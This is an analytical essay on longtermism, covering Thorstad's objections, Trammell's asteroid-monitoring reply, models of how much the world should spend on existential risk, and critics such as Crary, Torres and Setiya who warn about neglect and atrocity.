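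Cluelessness is worst for causes that work through long chains of social effects. Faster economic growth, moral reform and a pause in AI development could each make the future much better or much worse, and there are serious arguments in both directions. The problem is smallest for asteroid detection, but most of that work is already done. Pandemic preparation and technical AI safety probably fall in between, depending on how likely the first is to spread dangerous knowledge and the second is to speed up AI development.

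If existential risk stays high enough, or the effects of our actions fade fast enough, strong longtermism is false. Most of the good a donor can do would then lie in the near term, and she should fund bednets unless some project aimed at the far future also protects people alive today unusually well. This conclusion is hard to reach on expected value alone, because even a small chance of a long and stable future keeps the expected far-future benefits large. It is easier to reach for someone who refuses to base the decision on small probabilities.

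Cluelessness doesn't give a longtermist a reason to return to funding bednets, because their long-run effects are unknown too. To prefer bednets, she would need a reason to ignore those effects, and her uncertainty about them isn't one. If she accepts imprecise probabilities and the maximality rule, the far future may still matter more than anything else, yet give her no way to choose between several causes. She could then rule out any project that is worse than another on every reasonable set of probabilities, and choose among the rest for reasons unrelated to the far future, such as how many people now alive each would protect.

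## How many decisions and resources does longtermism govern?

Even if a few projects survive these doubts and do far more good in expectation than bednets, it doesn't follow that a transport minister should plan bus routes to benefit people over the next million years, or that the world should spend a large part of its income on the far future. Minimal longtermism allows longtermism to apply to only a few decisions and modest sums, which would make it advice for some donors, officials and people choosing careers rather than a complete moral outlook that applies to nearly everything.

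### When do far-future effects swamp the rest?

Thorstad asks how often the best choice is a *swamping option*, one whose expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects of any available option. Suppose a council can repair a bridge, which does 100 units of good this century and none later, or build a seed vault, which does 5 units this century and 3,000 afterwards. The vault is a swamping option because its 3,000 units of later benefit exceed the bridge's 100 units this century. If the vault's later benefits were only 80 units, it would not be a swamping option, and the council should repair the bridge.

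Thorstad concentrates on swamping options because they make longtermism revisionary. If the best way to help people now were usually close to the best way to help people later, longtermism could be true without changing what anyone did. He gives three arguments that swamping options are rare.

One reason is *rapid diminution*, where large long-term effects are so unlikely that they add little to an option's expected value. An action with a 10% chance of saving ten lives in the far future saves one life in expectation. If an effect ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely, the larger effects add 0.1 of a life, then 0.01, and so on, for a total of about 1.1 lives. If an effect ten times as large is only five times less likely, they add 2 lives, then 4, then 8, and the twentieth step alone adds about a million. The case for longtermism therefore depends on how quickly probabilities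 fall as effects get larger, as well as on whether enormous effects are possible.

Thorstad thinks they usually fall quickly, because historians and economists have found few actions whose effects clearly lasted. He notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A commenter called Trammell disputed this example in a reply to Mathers's (2025) EA Forum post, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. If the bombing set each city back ten years, its population could soon pass its old level and still be smaller at every later date than it would have been without the bombing. The recovery therefore shows that the cities were not permanently ruined, but it doesn't show that the bombing's effects on them have ended.

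Thorstad's second reason is *washing out*. He uses the term only for cancelling, when an action is about as likely to make the far future worse as better. The Roman sack of Carthage greatly affected later history, but even now it is hard to say whether the effect was good or bad. He borrows a formula to show how much a forecast should change the mind of someone who starts with no idea whether an action will help or harm:

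best estimate = forecast ÷ (1 + variance of forecasting errors ÷ variance of true effects)

Suppose an analyst forecasts that a project will save 1,000 future lives, but the variance of her errors is 99 times the variance of such projects' true effects. The best estimate is then 1,000 ÷ 100, or ten lives.

Thorstad expects the errors to be large. The few studies of 20- or 30-year forecasts give mixed results, and most professional forecasters refuse to predict rare events centuries away. Overall value is also harder to forecast than a single quantity. A charity may predict fairly well how many malaria deaths its bednets will prevent, but not their wider effects on society. Still, the formula reduces a forecast without bringing it to zero. A forecast of a trillion lives divided by a million is still a million lives, so washing out defeats the largest claims only if the uncertainty grows as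 fast as the claimed benefits do.

His third reason is *option unawareness*. Unlike the unawareness of outcomes discussed earlier, it concerns actions that a person could take but has not thought of. Thorstad imagines that attackers chase a woman into a dead end. She could stop them by breaking a steam pipe, and with enough thought she could work this out from what she sees and knows, but the idea never occurs to her. Many decision theorists would say she does nothing wrong by running or fighting instead.

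There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the course of history, but no donor knows who they are. A donor can choose only among the charities she has heard of, and Thorstad doubts that any of these does more good through its effects on history than by letting children see. If one option in a million were a swamping option, a list of a dozen options would have about a 0.001% chance of containing one, while a list of a billion almost certainly would. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying researchers to look for better options. This helps if researchers can find them in the existing literature, but less if finding them would require impossible calculations about particular children.

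### Asteroids and artificial intelligence

Thorstad accepts that a swamping option may have been available when the US Congress decided whether to fund the Spaceguard Survey. Surviving an asteroid could make a difference for a very long time, so the benefits need not diminish rapidly. Astronomers have evidence about past impacts and a good record of predicting orbits over long periods, which limits washing out. Congress also knew about the survey and could afford it. But the survey does more good than bednets only if the future is large enough.

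He thinks many other efforts to reduce existential risk are much less promising, and he poses longtermists a dilemma about rapid diminution. If existential risk is high, preventing one catastrophe gains little because another will probably follow. If it is low, people will struggle to identify the catastrophe to prevent. A longtermist can answer that the risk may be high now and low later, so the dilemma depends on rejecting this "time of perils" view.

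Thorstad gives more concrete examples of washing out. Effective altruists invested at least $30 million in the AI company OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. Longtermists on its board lost their seats after challenging the company's leadership in late 2023, and the investment may have helped to build dangerous systems. Longtermists also lobbied for limits on exports of computer chips to China, which may have worsened relations between the two most powerful countries. These examples are good reasons to doubt attempts to steer companies and governments. They are weaker evidence against technical research that finds flaws in AI systems, although that research can backfire too.

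On option unawareness, longtermists believe they have already found excellent options, such as AI safety research. Thorstad replies that critics doubt both the risks and the remedies. But those doubts are about how good a known option is, whereas option unawareness means that nobody has thought of the option. Thorstad doesn't claim to refute the case for reducing existential risk. He argues that longtermists must show, for each decision, either that these problems are absent or that the far future matters most despite them.

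### One good option may be enough

Trammell's main reply is that donors already have an option like the Spaceguard Survey. They can give to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which support the search for dangerous asteroids. He claims that even on fairly low estimates of the future's value, a dollar given this way does more than twice as much good in the long term as a dollar given to the best charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell does in the short term.

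The factor of two lets him draw a conclusion about the best donation without knowing what it is. Suppose a dollar can do at most 1 unit of short-term good, and a dollar spent on asteroid monitoring does 2.1 units of long-term good. The best donation must then do at least 2.1 units of good per dollar in total. At most 1 of those units can be short-term, so more than half of its benefits must be long-term. It might be a donation to a health charity, if saving a particular child had large enough effects centuries later.

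Trammell's argument is a strong answer to the claim that longtermism applies to few decisions about giving. Thorstad himself says that a single swamping option may be enough to make longtermism true of a decision, however many poor options are also available. Trammell can therefore accept that most actions have unpredictable long-run effects.

Trammell says he is defending only the claim that Greaves and MacAskill had answered Thorstad's argument before Thorstad made it, not work on AI risk or longtermism itself. A critic can still reject Trammell's premises, for instance by arguing that some other charity does much more short-term good than GiveWell's top charities, or that human survival is bad. The claim about asteroid monitoring also assumes a large future. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for finding the remaining large asteroids, a donation does twice as much good as one spent on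 bednets only if the expected number of future lives is at least 1.7 × 10¹⁷. That is below their low estimate but far above their restricted one.

Other commenters thought that Trammell had won a narrow point. Karthik Tadepalli asked why longtermists don't give every dollar to asteroid monitoring if it is so good, and complained that asteroid monitoring was being used to defend funding AI work, which is very different. Trammell replied that most longtermists think other projects are better, and that asteroids provide a more cautious argument for people who disagree. David T suggested that asteroid monitoring may already have all the money it needs. He added that if AI is likely to destroy or transform civilisation within decades, an asteroid survey will do little for the far future. Trammell accepted these as reasonable challenges to his second premise, but said that they don't appear in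 Thorstad's paper.

The reply also applies only to people who are free to give to any cause. A charity for the blind can't send its money to astronomers, and Greaves and Tarsney point out that if a transport minister tried to spend her budget on AI safety, her superiors or the courts would stop her. In an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad called this the "area challenge" and argued that swamping options often disappear once a decision is limited to one cause.

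### Does breakfast affect the far future?

Greaves and Tarsney consider two ways of extending longtermism to ordinary choices. The simpler one concerns money. Suppose a woman gives half of what is left of her salary each month to an organisation that works to prevent engineered pandemics. If she spends $3 less on breakfast, the organisation receives another $1.50. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for pandemic spending, $1.50 saves three million future lives on their main estimate and 0.0003 of a life on their restricted one. The lower figure is about a week of one person's life, which probably matters more than a nicer breakfast.

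Few people have made such a commitment, and some choices, such as where to sit at the family dinner table, cost nothing. The *many levers* argument is meant to cover both. It begins with large features of society that probably affect the long-term future, such as economic growth, population, education, norms of tolerance and the relative power of different countries. Faster growth might help or harm distant generations, but the arguments on the two sides are very unlikely to balance exactly. Almost every choice affects at least one of these features a little. A nutritious breakfast may make someone more productive at work, while an expensive one leaves her with less to save. If enough is at stake in the future, the argument goes, even this tiny influence matters more than how the breakfast tastes.

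The answer then depends on how large the stakes are and how weakly a decision affects them. Suppose your choice of breakfast raises the probability of a good future by one in 10²⁵. If that future would contain 10³⁰ lives, the choice is worth 100,000 lives in expectation. If it would contain only 10¹⁴ lives, the choice is worth about a fortieth of a second of one life, and you should choose the breakfast you prefer.

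Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive because it depends on two unknown quantities. Spending on existential risk might do a hundred times as much good as spending on bednets, or more than ten billion times as much. It is just as unclear how much of that advantage remains when an action affects existential risk only through a long chain of causes. Thorstad thinks rapid diminution and washing out will often remove the advantage, and that reducing existential risk may not be astronomically valuable to begin with.

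Even if the far-future effects of breakfast are large, they may not help anyone choose what to eat. The many levers argument suggests that the good and bad effects of growth don't balance exactly, but not which are greater. Someone who can't tell whether faster growth is good in the long run has no reason to prefer the breakfast that increases it. She might do better to look for habits that usually help. According to Thorstad, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested that people should make most everyday decisions, including what to talk about at dinner, by aiming at simpler goals that tend to go with a better future. Since these goals might include honesty and good judgement, a longtermist's daily life could look fairly conventional.

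### How much should the world spend?

To estimate the best level of spending, Greaves and Tarsney need to know how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar declines. They assume *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed this pattern for scientific knowledge, and Cotton-Barratt has argued that it roughly holds for problems of unknown difficulty and for fields with many problems, provided spending is neither very small nor very large. Greaves and Tarsney call the case for the pattern far from conclusive.

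In their example, the world can spend its output on only two things, reducing existential risk and present consumption. It now spends 0.001% of its output, about $1 billion a year, on reducing risk. Suppose that the next dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who lives on $500 a year. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to total spending. If the world spent ten times as much on risk, or 0.01% of its output, the next dollar would do only as much good as a dollar given to the person on $500.
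2. World output is about $12,500 per person, so $500 is 4% of an equal share. If the world consumed only 4% of its output and divided it equally, everyone would live on $500. An extra dollar of consumption would then do as much good as it does for the poorest people today.
3. The next dollar is therefore equally valuable in both uses when risk spending is 0.01% of output and consumption is 4%, a ratio of 1 to 400. Because returns are logarithmic in both, this remains true whenever the ratio is 1 to 400.
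4. The best way to divide the whole of output is in that ratio. Risk reduction gets 1 part in 401, or about 0.25%.

Now suppose the next dollar spent on risk does 10,000 times as much good as a dollar given to the poorest. The world would have to spend 10% of its output on risk, instead of 0.01%, before the next dollar spent on risk did only as much good as a dollar given to the poorest. The best ratio of risk spending to consumption is then 10 to 4, so risk reduction gets 10/14, or about 71%.

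If the next dollar spent on risk does R times more good today, the best share for risk reduction is R ÷ (R + 4,000). The table shows a few results.

| Advantage of the next dollar spent on risk (R) | Best share of output for reducing risk | Left for each person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | $12,469 |
| 100 | 2.4% | $12,195 |
| 1,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | 71% | $3,571 |
| 1 million | 99.6% | $50 |

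The model stops being useful in the last row, since people with $50 a year would starve before they prevented any catastrophes. The amounts per person also assume equal shares, which would give the poorest seven times as much as they have now even if 71% of output went to reducing risk. If everyone instead gave up 71% of their present income, someone living on $500 would be left with about $143. The recommended total is the same in both cases, so the model leaves out much of what people would care about most.

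Greaves and Tarsney believe that some longtermists would put the advantage at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, and that the evidence allows both views. The main reason is that nobody knows how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a loss of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, while Bostrom has suggested that a civilisation spread through space could support at least 10⁵⁴. Giving even slightly more credence to the larger figure can raise the expected loss by several orders of magnitude. We cannot determine from experiments or historical records how much credence it deserves.

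The result also depends on logarithmic returns, under which doubling the spending on risk makes the next dollar half as valuable. If doubling made the next dollar a quarter as valuable instead, the best share would be about 0.5% rather than 71%, even with an advantage of 10,000. A longtermist who is certain that the future is vast can therefore favour a small budget if she expects researchers to run out of good projects quickly.

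Economists have reached high spending figures without counting future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from what people would pay to avoid dying. He estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If AI posed that risk over the next twenty years, spending 5% of output a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% is worthwhile. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts 1% of American output at more than $310 billion a year and reports that some of his scenarios support spending more than 20%.

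Jones's lower figure is four times the 0.25% in Greaves and Tarsney's cautious case. This is partly because he compares safety with ordinary consumption in a rich country, whereas they begin by comparing it with help for the world's poorest people. An extra dollar means much less to an average American than to someone living on $500 a year, so the American loses less by giving it up for safety.

### Would a longtermist society be bleak?

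Spending heavily on the far future might be a terrible burden or quite pleasant, depending on what the money buys. Greaves and Tarsney describe two possible societies. In one, most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety laboratories or counterterrorism. Farmers grow just enough rice and beans to keep these workers alive, and schools train only the next generation of workers. Health care is scarce because letting people die is often cheaper, and there is almost no art, sport or entertainment.

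In the other society, good opportunities for specialised work on existential risk soon run out, and that work takes only a small part of the world's output. After that, the best ways to reduce risk, such as competent government, a working economy and good education, also help people alive now. They reduce risk because free and prosperous people are more likely to have useful ideas, cooperate on large projects and resist dangerous forms of extremism. Someone who cared only about the present might aim for much the same society.

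Greaves and Tarsney find the bleak society somewhat less plausible. They expect that people would burn out or rebel, and that the resulting conflict would limit what longtermists could demand. This is a good reason to doubt that such misery would make humanity safer, but the best society might still demand heavy sacrifices. People have accepted them during wars, and a government with loyal AI police might not need their consent. The pleasant society also has a problem, because education and economic growth already receive a lot of spending. If spending more on them hardly reduces existential risk, the best long-term budget might be small.

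Greaves and Tarsney argue that even if the bleak society really would be best for everyone who will ever live, a duty to create it follows only if people must always do whatever has the best consequences. Anyone who finds that requirement too demanding should reject it, and need not change her mind about how valuable the future is. People already reason this way about poverty. Someone may believe that giving away 99% of her income would do the most good, deny that she has to, and still think she ought to give a fair share. Greaves and Tarsney likewise think it much more plausible that society should move some significant way towards the best allocation than that it should not move at all.

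Their model gives some support to this compromise, though they don't make the point. Raising spending on risk from 0.001% to 1% of output would take about ten doublings, and raising it to 71% would take about sixteen. Since each doubling does the same amount of good, a society that spent 1% would get roughly 62% of the benefit of spending 71%, while its members kept 99% of their income. At that level, the next dollar would still do ten times as much good as a dollar given to the poorest, so there would be a strong reason to spend more. But most of the good would come from the first 1%, which is the easiest part of the sacrifice to defend as a duty.

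## Does longtermism recommend anything that other views do not?

Part of that first 1% can be justified without appealing to the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a 2024 working paper that became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. If they are right, longtermism might add little to the ordinary wish to stay alive. Some critics fear instead that it goes much too far beyond other views, and could excuse the neglect of present injustice or even mass killing.

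### The case from present people's interests

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. The remaining 17% is equivalent to a risk of about 1.85% per decade. The world has fewer than nine billion people and such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of them, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

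To put a price on this risk, they use the *value of a statistical life*. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million for a change that saves one of them on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and its range starts at about $7 million. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research would together cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
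2. Shulman and Thornley assume that this package would lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today, which is well above the cost.

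About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the 0.1 figure. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.06 points, about a thirtieth of the total. If the total risk were a tenth of that estimate, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even. The argument therefore relies on longtermists' estimates of the danger, though not on their values. It also assumes that every AI catastrophe is deadly, but Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes where people survive under permanent AI control.

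The case for pandemic preparation is stronger because it doesn't depend on a catastrophe of that scale. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad strikes about once a century, lowering its annual probability from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures make up nearly all of the package's cost, at about $30 billion a year. AI safety and nuclear diplomacy get at most $10 billion each for the whole decade. On the cautious figures, $10 billion of AI work pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

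People who expect a catastrophe within their own lifetimes have even less need of longtermism to justify trying to prevent it. If $1 billion spent on AI safety removes 1% of the risk from AI, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, it saves more people alive today, in expectation, than the same money spent on bednets whenever the chance of AI killing everyone soon is above about 0.3%. If the money removed only 0.01% of the risk, the threshold would be about 31%, and most people would need to count future generations to prefer AI safety.

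### A challenge to name one new idea

*Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, an EA Forum post from late 2025, asks for a single proposal that meets four conditions. It must have strong evidence and reasoning behind it, and it must be feasible now or soon. A longtermist must have proposed it since the word "longtermism" appeared in 2017, and concern for the near term must not already lead people to do it.

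The post finds no such proposal. Work on existential risk fails the test because Parfit and Bostrom made the case for it long before 2017. Economic growth and moral progress pay off within a lifetime, and people already pursue both. Space exploration can wait a century. Patient philanthropy might leave a few foundations with at least 40% of society's wealth within 500 years.

Commenters objected to the demand for novelty. One compared longtermism to the discovery that a drug for diabetes also treats obesity, which gave many more people a reason to take it. Another argued that longtermism could matter a great deal just by changing which familiar cause comes first. The post's author agreed that doubling the world's spending on asteroid defence would count as a new proposal if a new idea justified it, but replied that Bostrom's older arguments already supported the increase. The remaining dispute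 is mainly about who deserves credit for the argument, which doesn't matter to a donor deciding where to give.

### Where the advice differs

The fourth condition is a better test because it concerns what people would stop funding if only the present counted. Much of the answer depends on how small a reduction in risk justifies the spending. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, spending $1 billion on preventing extinction is worthwhile for Americans if it lowers the risk by about one in 1.2 million. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the same $1 billion does more good than bednets if it lowers the risk by more than one in 400 million. A longtermist could therefore support projects over 300 times less effective than the American test requires.

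Shulman and Thornley reply that these extra projects would hardly change the total risk, since the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and many measures make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

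Shulman and Thornley's conclusion requires the benefits of spending to decline very steeply. It would be wrong in Greaves and Tarsney's model, where each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. Adding $40 billion a year would be nearly four doublings, and raising spending to a fifth of national output would take about seven more, so in that model most of the possible reduction in risk would come from spending beyond the level that cost-benefit analysis justifies. Nobody has evidence about returns at that scale. Even if Shulman and Thornley are right about those returns, a further one-in-a-million reduction in risk would be worth 100 million lives on the restricted estimate.

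The two approaches can also disagree about whom to save. Shulman and Thornley use the term *pure longtermist goods* for things that do little for people today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges, large bunkers from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. The choice might be between refuges and nuclear diplomacy that would cut the century's 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war by a tenth. If such a war would kill five billion people, the diplomacy saves 25 million lives in expectation. But Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, so cutting that by a tenth reduces existential risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

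Now suppose that the refuges would hold 10,000 people and lower existential risk by 0.05 points. They would save almost nobody alive today, so a government concerned only with its present citizens should choose the diplomacy. But on the restricted estimate, the refuges are worth 50 billion future lives and the diplomacy only 10 billion. The figures for the refuges are invented, and a nuclear war could leave humanity more exposed to other dangers, which would strengthen the case for diplomacy. Still, a longtermist could reasonably rank the survival of a small remnant above the safety of most people now living.

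Patient philanthropy and rules about who may claim other star systems likewise appeal mainly to people who give full weight to those living centuries from now. At a discount rate of 3%, which American agencies often use, a benefit of $1 trillion in a thousand years is worth about 15 cents today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give almost no weight to who will own the galaxy. The advice to postpone space exploration doesn't settle that question, because the rules could be much harder to change once somebody has started claiming stars. These proposals seem distinctively longtermist, but they have much less evidence behind them than pandemic preparation does.

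### Present injustice and extreme measures

The philosopher Alice Crary objects to how longtermists think as well as to what they recommend. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that they try to measure wellbeing from a detached point of view so that they can compare people across places and times. She thinks injustice can't be seen from that point of view. To understand what anti-racist or Indigenous movements are protesting, people need to know the history of the institutions that keep harming people, and a total of wellbeing leaves this out. She also thinks the abstract question of whether adding happy people makes the world better is incoherent. If so, calculations that depend on the answer are worthless.

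Climate change is Crary's main example. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at one in a thousand and the risk from AI at one in ten, and he and MacAskill treat climate change as less urgent. Crary replies that it is already killing and displacing huge numbers of people, and that the harm falls mostly on groups made vulnerable by long histories of injustice. The remedies Ord and MacAskill discuss, such as clean energy and international agreements, would leave the present economic system in place. She believes this helps explain why longtermism attracts billionaires, since it lets them see themselves as rescuers instead of asking how they became rich. Their foundations can then influence public life without answering to voters.

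Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach raise a similar worry about power in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), where they ask who gets to decide which people make sacrifices for the future. They suggest that an investor in AI might promote fears of extinction to distract the public from harms his products already cause. They also point out that billionaires who are developing AI fund many of the institutes that study its existential risk. This funding is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what the donors intend or whether the risk is real.

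Émile Torres, who once wrote a book defending longtermism, now thinks it is worse than neglectful because it gives people an excuse to dismiss atrocities. Torres also fears that those who believe the stakes are cosmic may use extraordinary means against anyone in their way. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for Current Affairs, Torres quotes Bostrom's description of disasters such as the world wars as "mere ripples" when one looks at humanity as a whole. Torres says longtermists would choose to benefit ten billion people in the far future over lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty. In *Against longtermism*, Torres calls the view quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

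Torres and Crary both cite a passage in Beckstead's thesis where he suggests that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that rich countries innovate more, so saving lives there may have larger effects on the future. In a note added later, Beckstead denied that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and said that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary answers that Beckstead has not given up the reasoning behind his original claim.

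In *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), the philosopher Kieran Setiya gives the arithmetic behind fears that longtermism could justify atrocities. He supposes that eight trillion more people will live if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves eight million lives in expectation. A utilitarian should prefer this to saving a million people today, and should even kill a million people to achieve it, provided there were no other bad effects. But Setiya says that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, and that their altruism respects other people's rights.

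Setiya disagrees with MacAskill about population ethics. According to City Journal, Setiya argues that it is natural to think of losing 99% of humanity as almost as bad as losing everyone. This is the opposite of Parfit's judgement, and anyone who agrees with Setiya has a strong reason to choose nuclear diplomacy over refuges. Long Now Boston, which recommends Setiya's review, quotes the view that we should care about the continuation of "the human story" and not about the number of lives. Someone with that view can still want to prevent extinction, but has no reason to want a population of trillions.

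### What keeps the numbers in check?

In *Response to Phil Torres' ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but denies that they apply to newer accounts by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* also objects that Torres misstates the view and overlooks how much longtermists disagree with one another. In *A harmful idea*, Torres replies at length to one defender, Avital Balwit, whom Torres accuses of getting almost everything wrong.

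Greaves and MacAskill can answer the case of killing a million people with their exception for serious moral constraints. How much this protects people depends on whether the ban on killing can be overridden when enough is at stake. Suppose someone may kill an innocent person if this saves at least a million lives in expectation. On the main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a quintillion would meet this threshold, so the constraint would forbid almost nothing that helped humanity survive. A longtermist who wants a real safeguard has to say that the constraint can never be overridden, or that tiny chances of helping possible people don't count towards the threshold. Crary's complaint that longtermists offer few safeguards is fair against longtermists who say neither.

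A ban on killing also doesn't prevent neglect, since a donor who funds AI safety instead of famine relief kills nobody. But Crary's argument suggests another limit that longtermists could accept. If a country became rich partly by exploiting others, it may owe them compensation, and giving the money to a better cause wouldn't settle that debt. Longtermism would then apply only to the money left after the country had paid.

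Doubt about which moral theory is true might also protect present people, but only if those who have it don't divide their money by the number of lives at stake under each theory. Crary thinks longtermists lean towards utilitarianism despite admitting such doubt. Suppose a donor with $10 million is 40% confident in total utilitarianism and 60% confident in a theory that puts present injustice first. If she divides her money in proportion to her confidence, $6 million goes to fighting injustice. If she instead multiplies her confidence in each theory by the number of lives at stake, all the money may go to utilitarian causes, even if she is only 1% confident in utilitarianism.

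Shulman and Thornley appeal to what citizens of a democracy would accept. They warn that a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might move towards the bleak society that Greaves and Tarsney imagine. It might even pay scientists not to work on slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Most citizens would reject such a policy. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit, in politics, to measures that pass a cost-benefit test. The test would include what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, so if Americans would give an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

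Longtermists could still try to persuade people to pay more. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were also asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley think a public commitment would reassure people who fear that longtermists in government would go too far.

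That is a good answer to Torres's fears about state power, as long as longtermists keep the commitment. It doesn't answer Crary's objection to private foundations, which don't need voters' approval. Relying on willingness to pay also brings back a problem that Crary and Torres see in Beckstead's thesis. Rich people can pay more to avoid a risk of death, so a worldwide cost-benefit test would value their lives more unless governments corrected for income.

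### Can longtermism be both redundant and dangerous?

Shulman and Thornley think longtermism isn't needed to justify much more spending than governments do now, and that it would demand far too much if taken as a basis for policy. Crary also finds its advice both familiar and alarming. She says that environmental and anti-racist movements have long fought for the livable future that longtermists present as their own discovery. The two complaints are compatible if they concern different recommendations. For example, longtermism's advice could be familiar for the next $40 billion and alarming for the next $4 trillion.

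| Version | What it adds | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal longtermism | Little while governments spend less than a cost-benefit test supports | Redundancy, and Crary's objection to the usual argument for it |
| Axiological strong longtermism | A different ranking of projects, such as refuges above nuclear diplomacy | Setiya's doubts about the value of extra people |
| Deontic strong longtermism | A duty to follow that ranking when no serious constraint forbids it | Neglect of present people, and atrocity if the constraints are weak |
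| Total utilitarianism with a vast expected future | A duty to do whatever is best, with no constraints | Torres's fears and Setiya's case of killing a million people |

Crary says that her argument applies to both weak and strong longtermism. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* likewise criticises both moderate and radical versions, arguing that they rest on the utilitarian idea that we should maximise whatever is valuable. But someone can accept minimal longtermism without that idea. For example, a person might support pandemic vaccines without calculating the expected number of lives saved, because they think justice requires each generation to leave the next a habitable world.

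A longtermist and a citizen who just wants to survive the decade could both vote for the same pandemic budget. They would start to disagree once the government had paid for everything that passed a cost-benefit test and had to decide whether to build refuges where people could survive a catastrophe.
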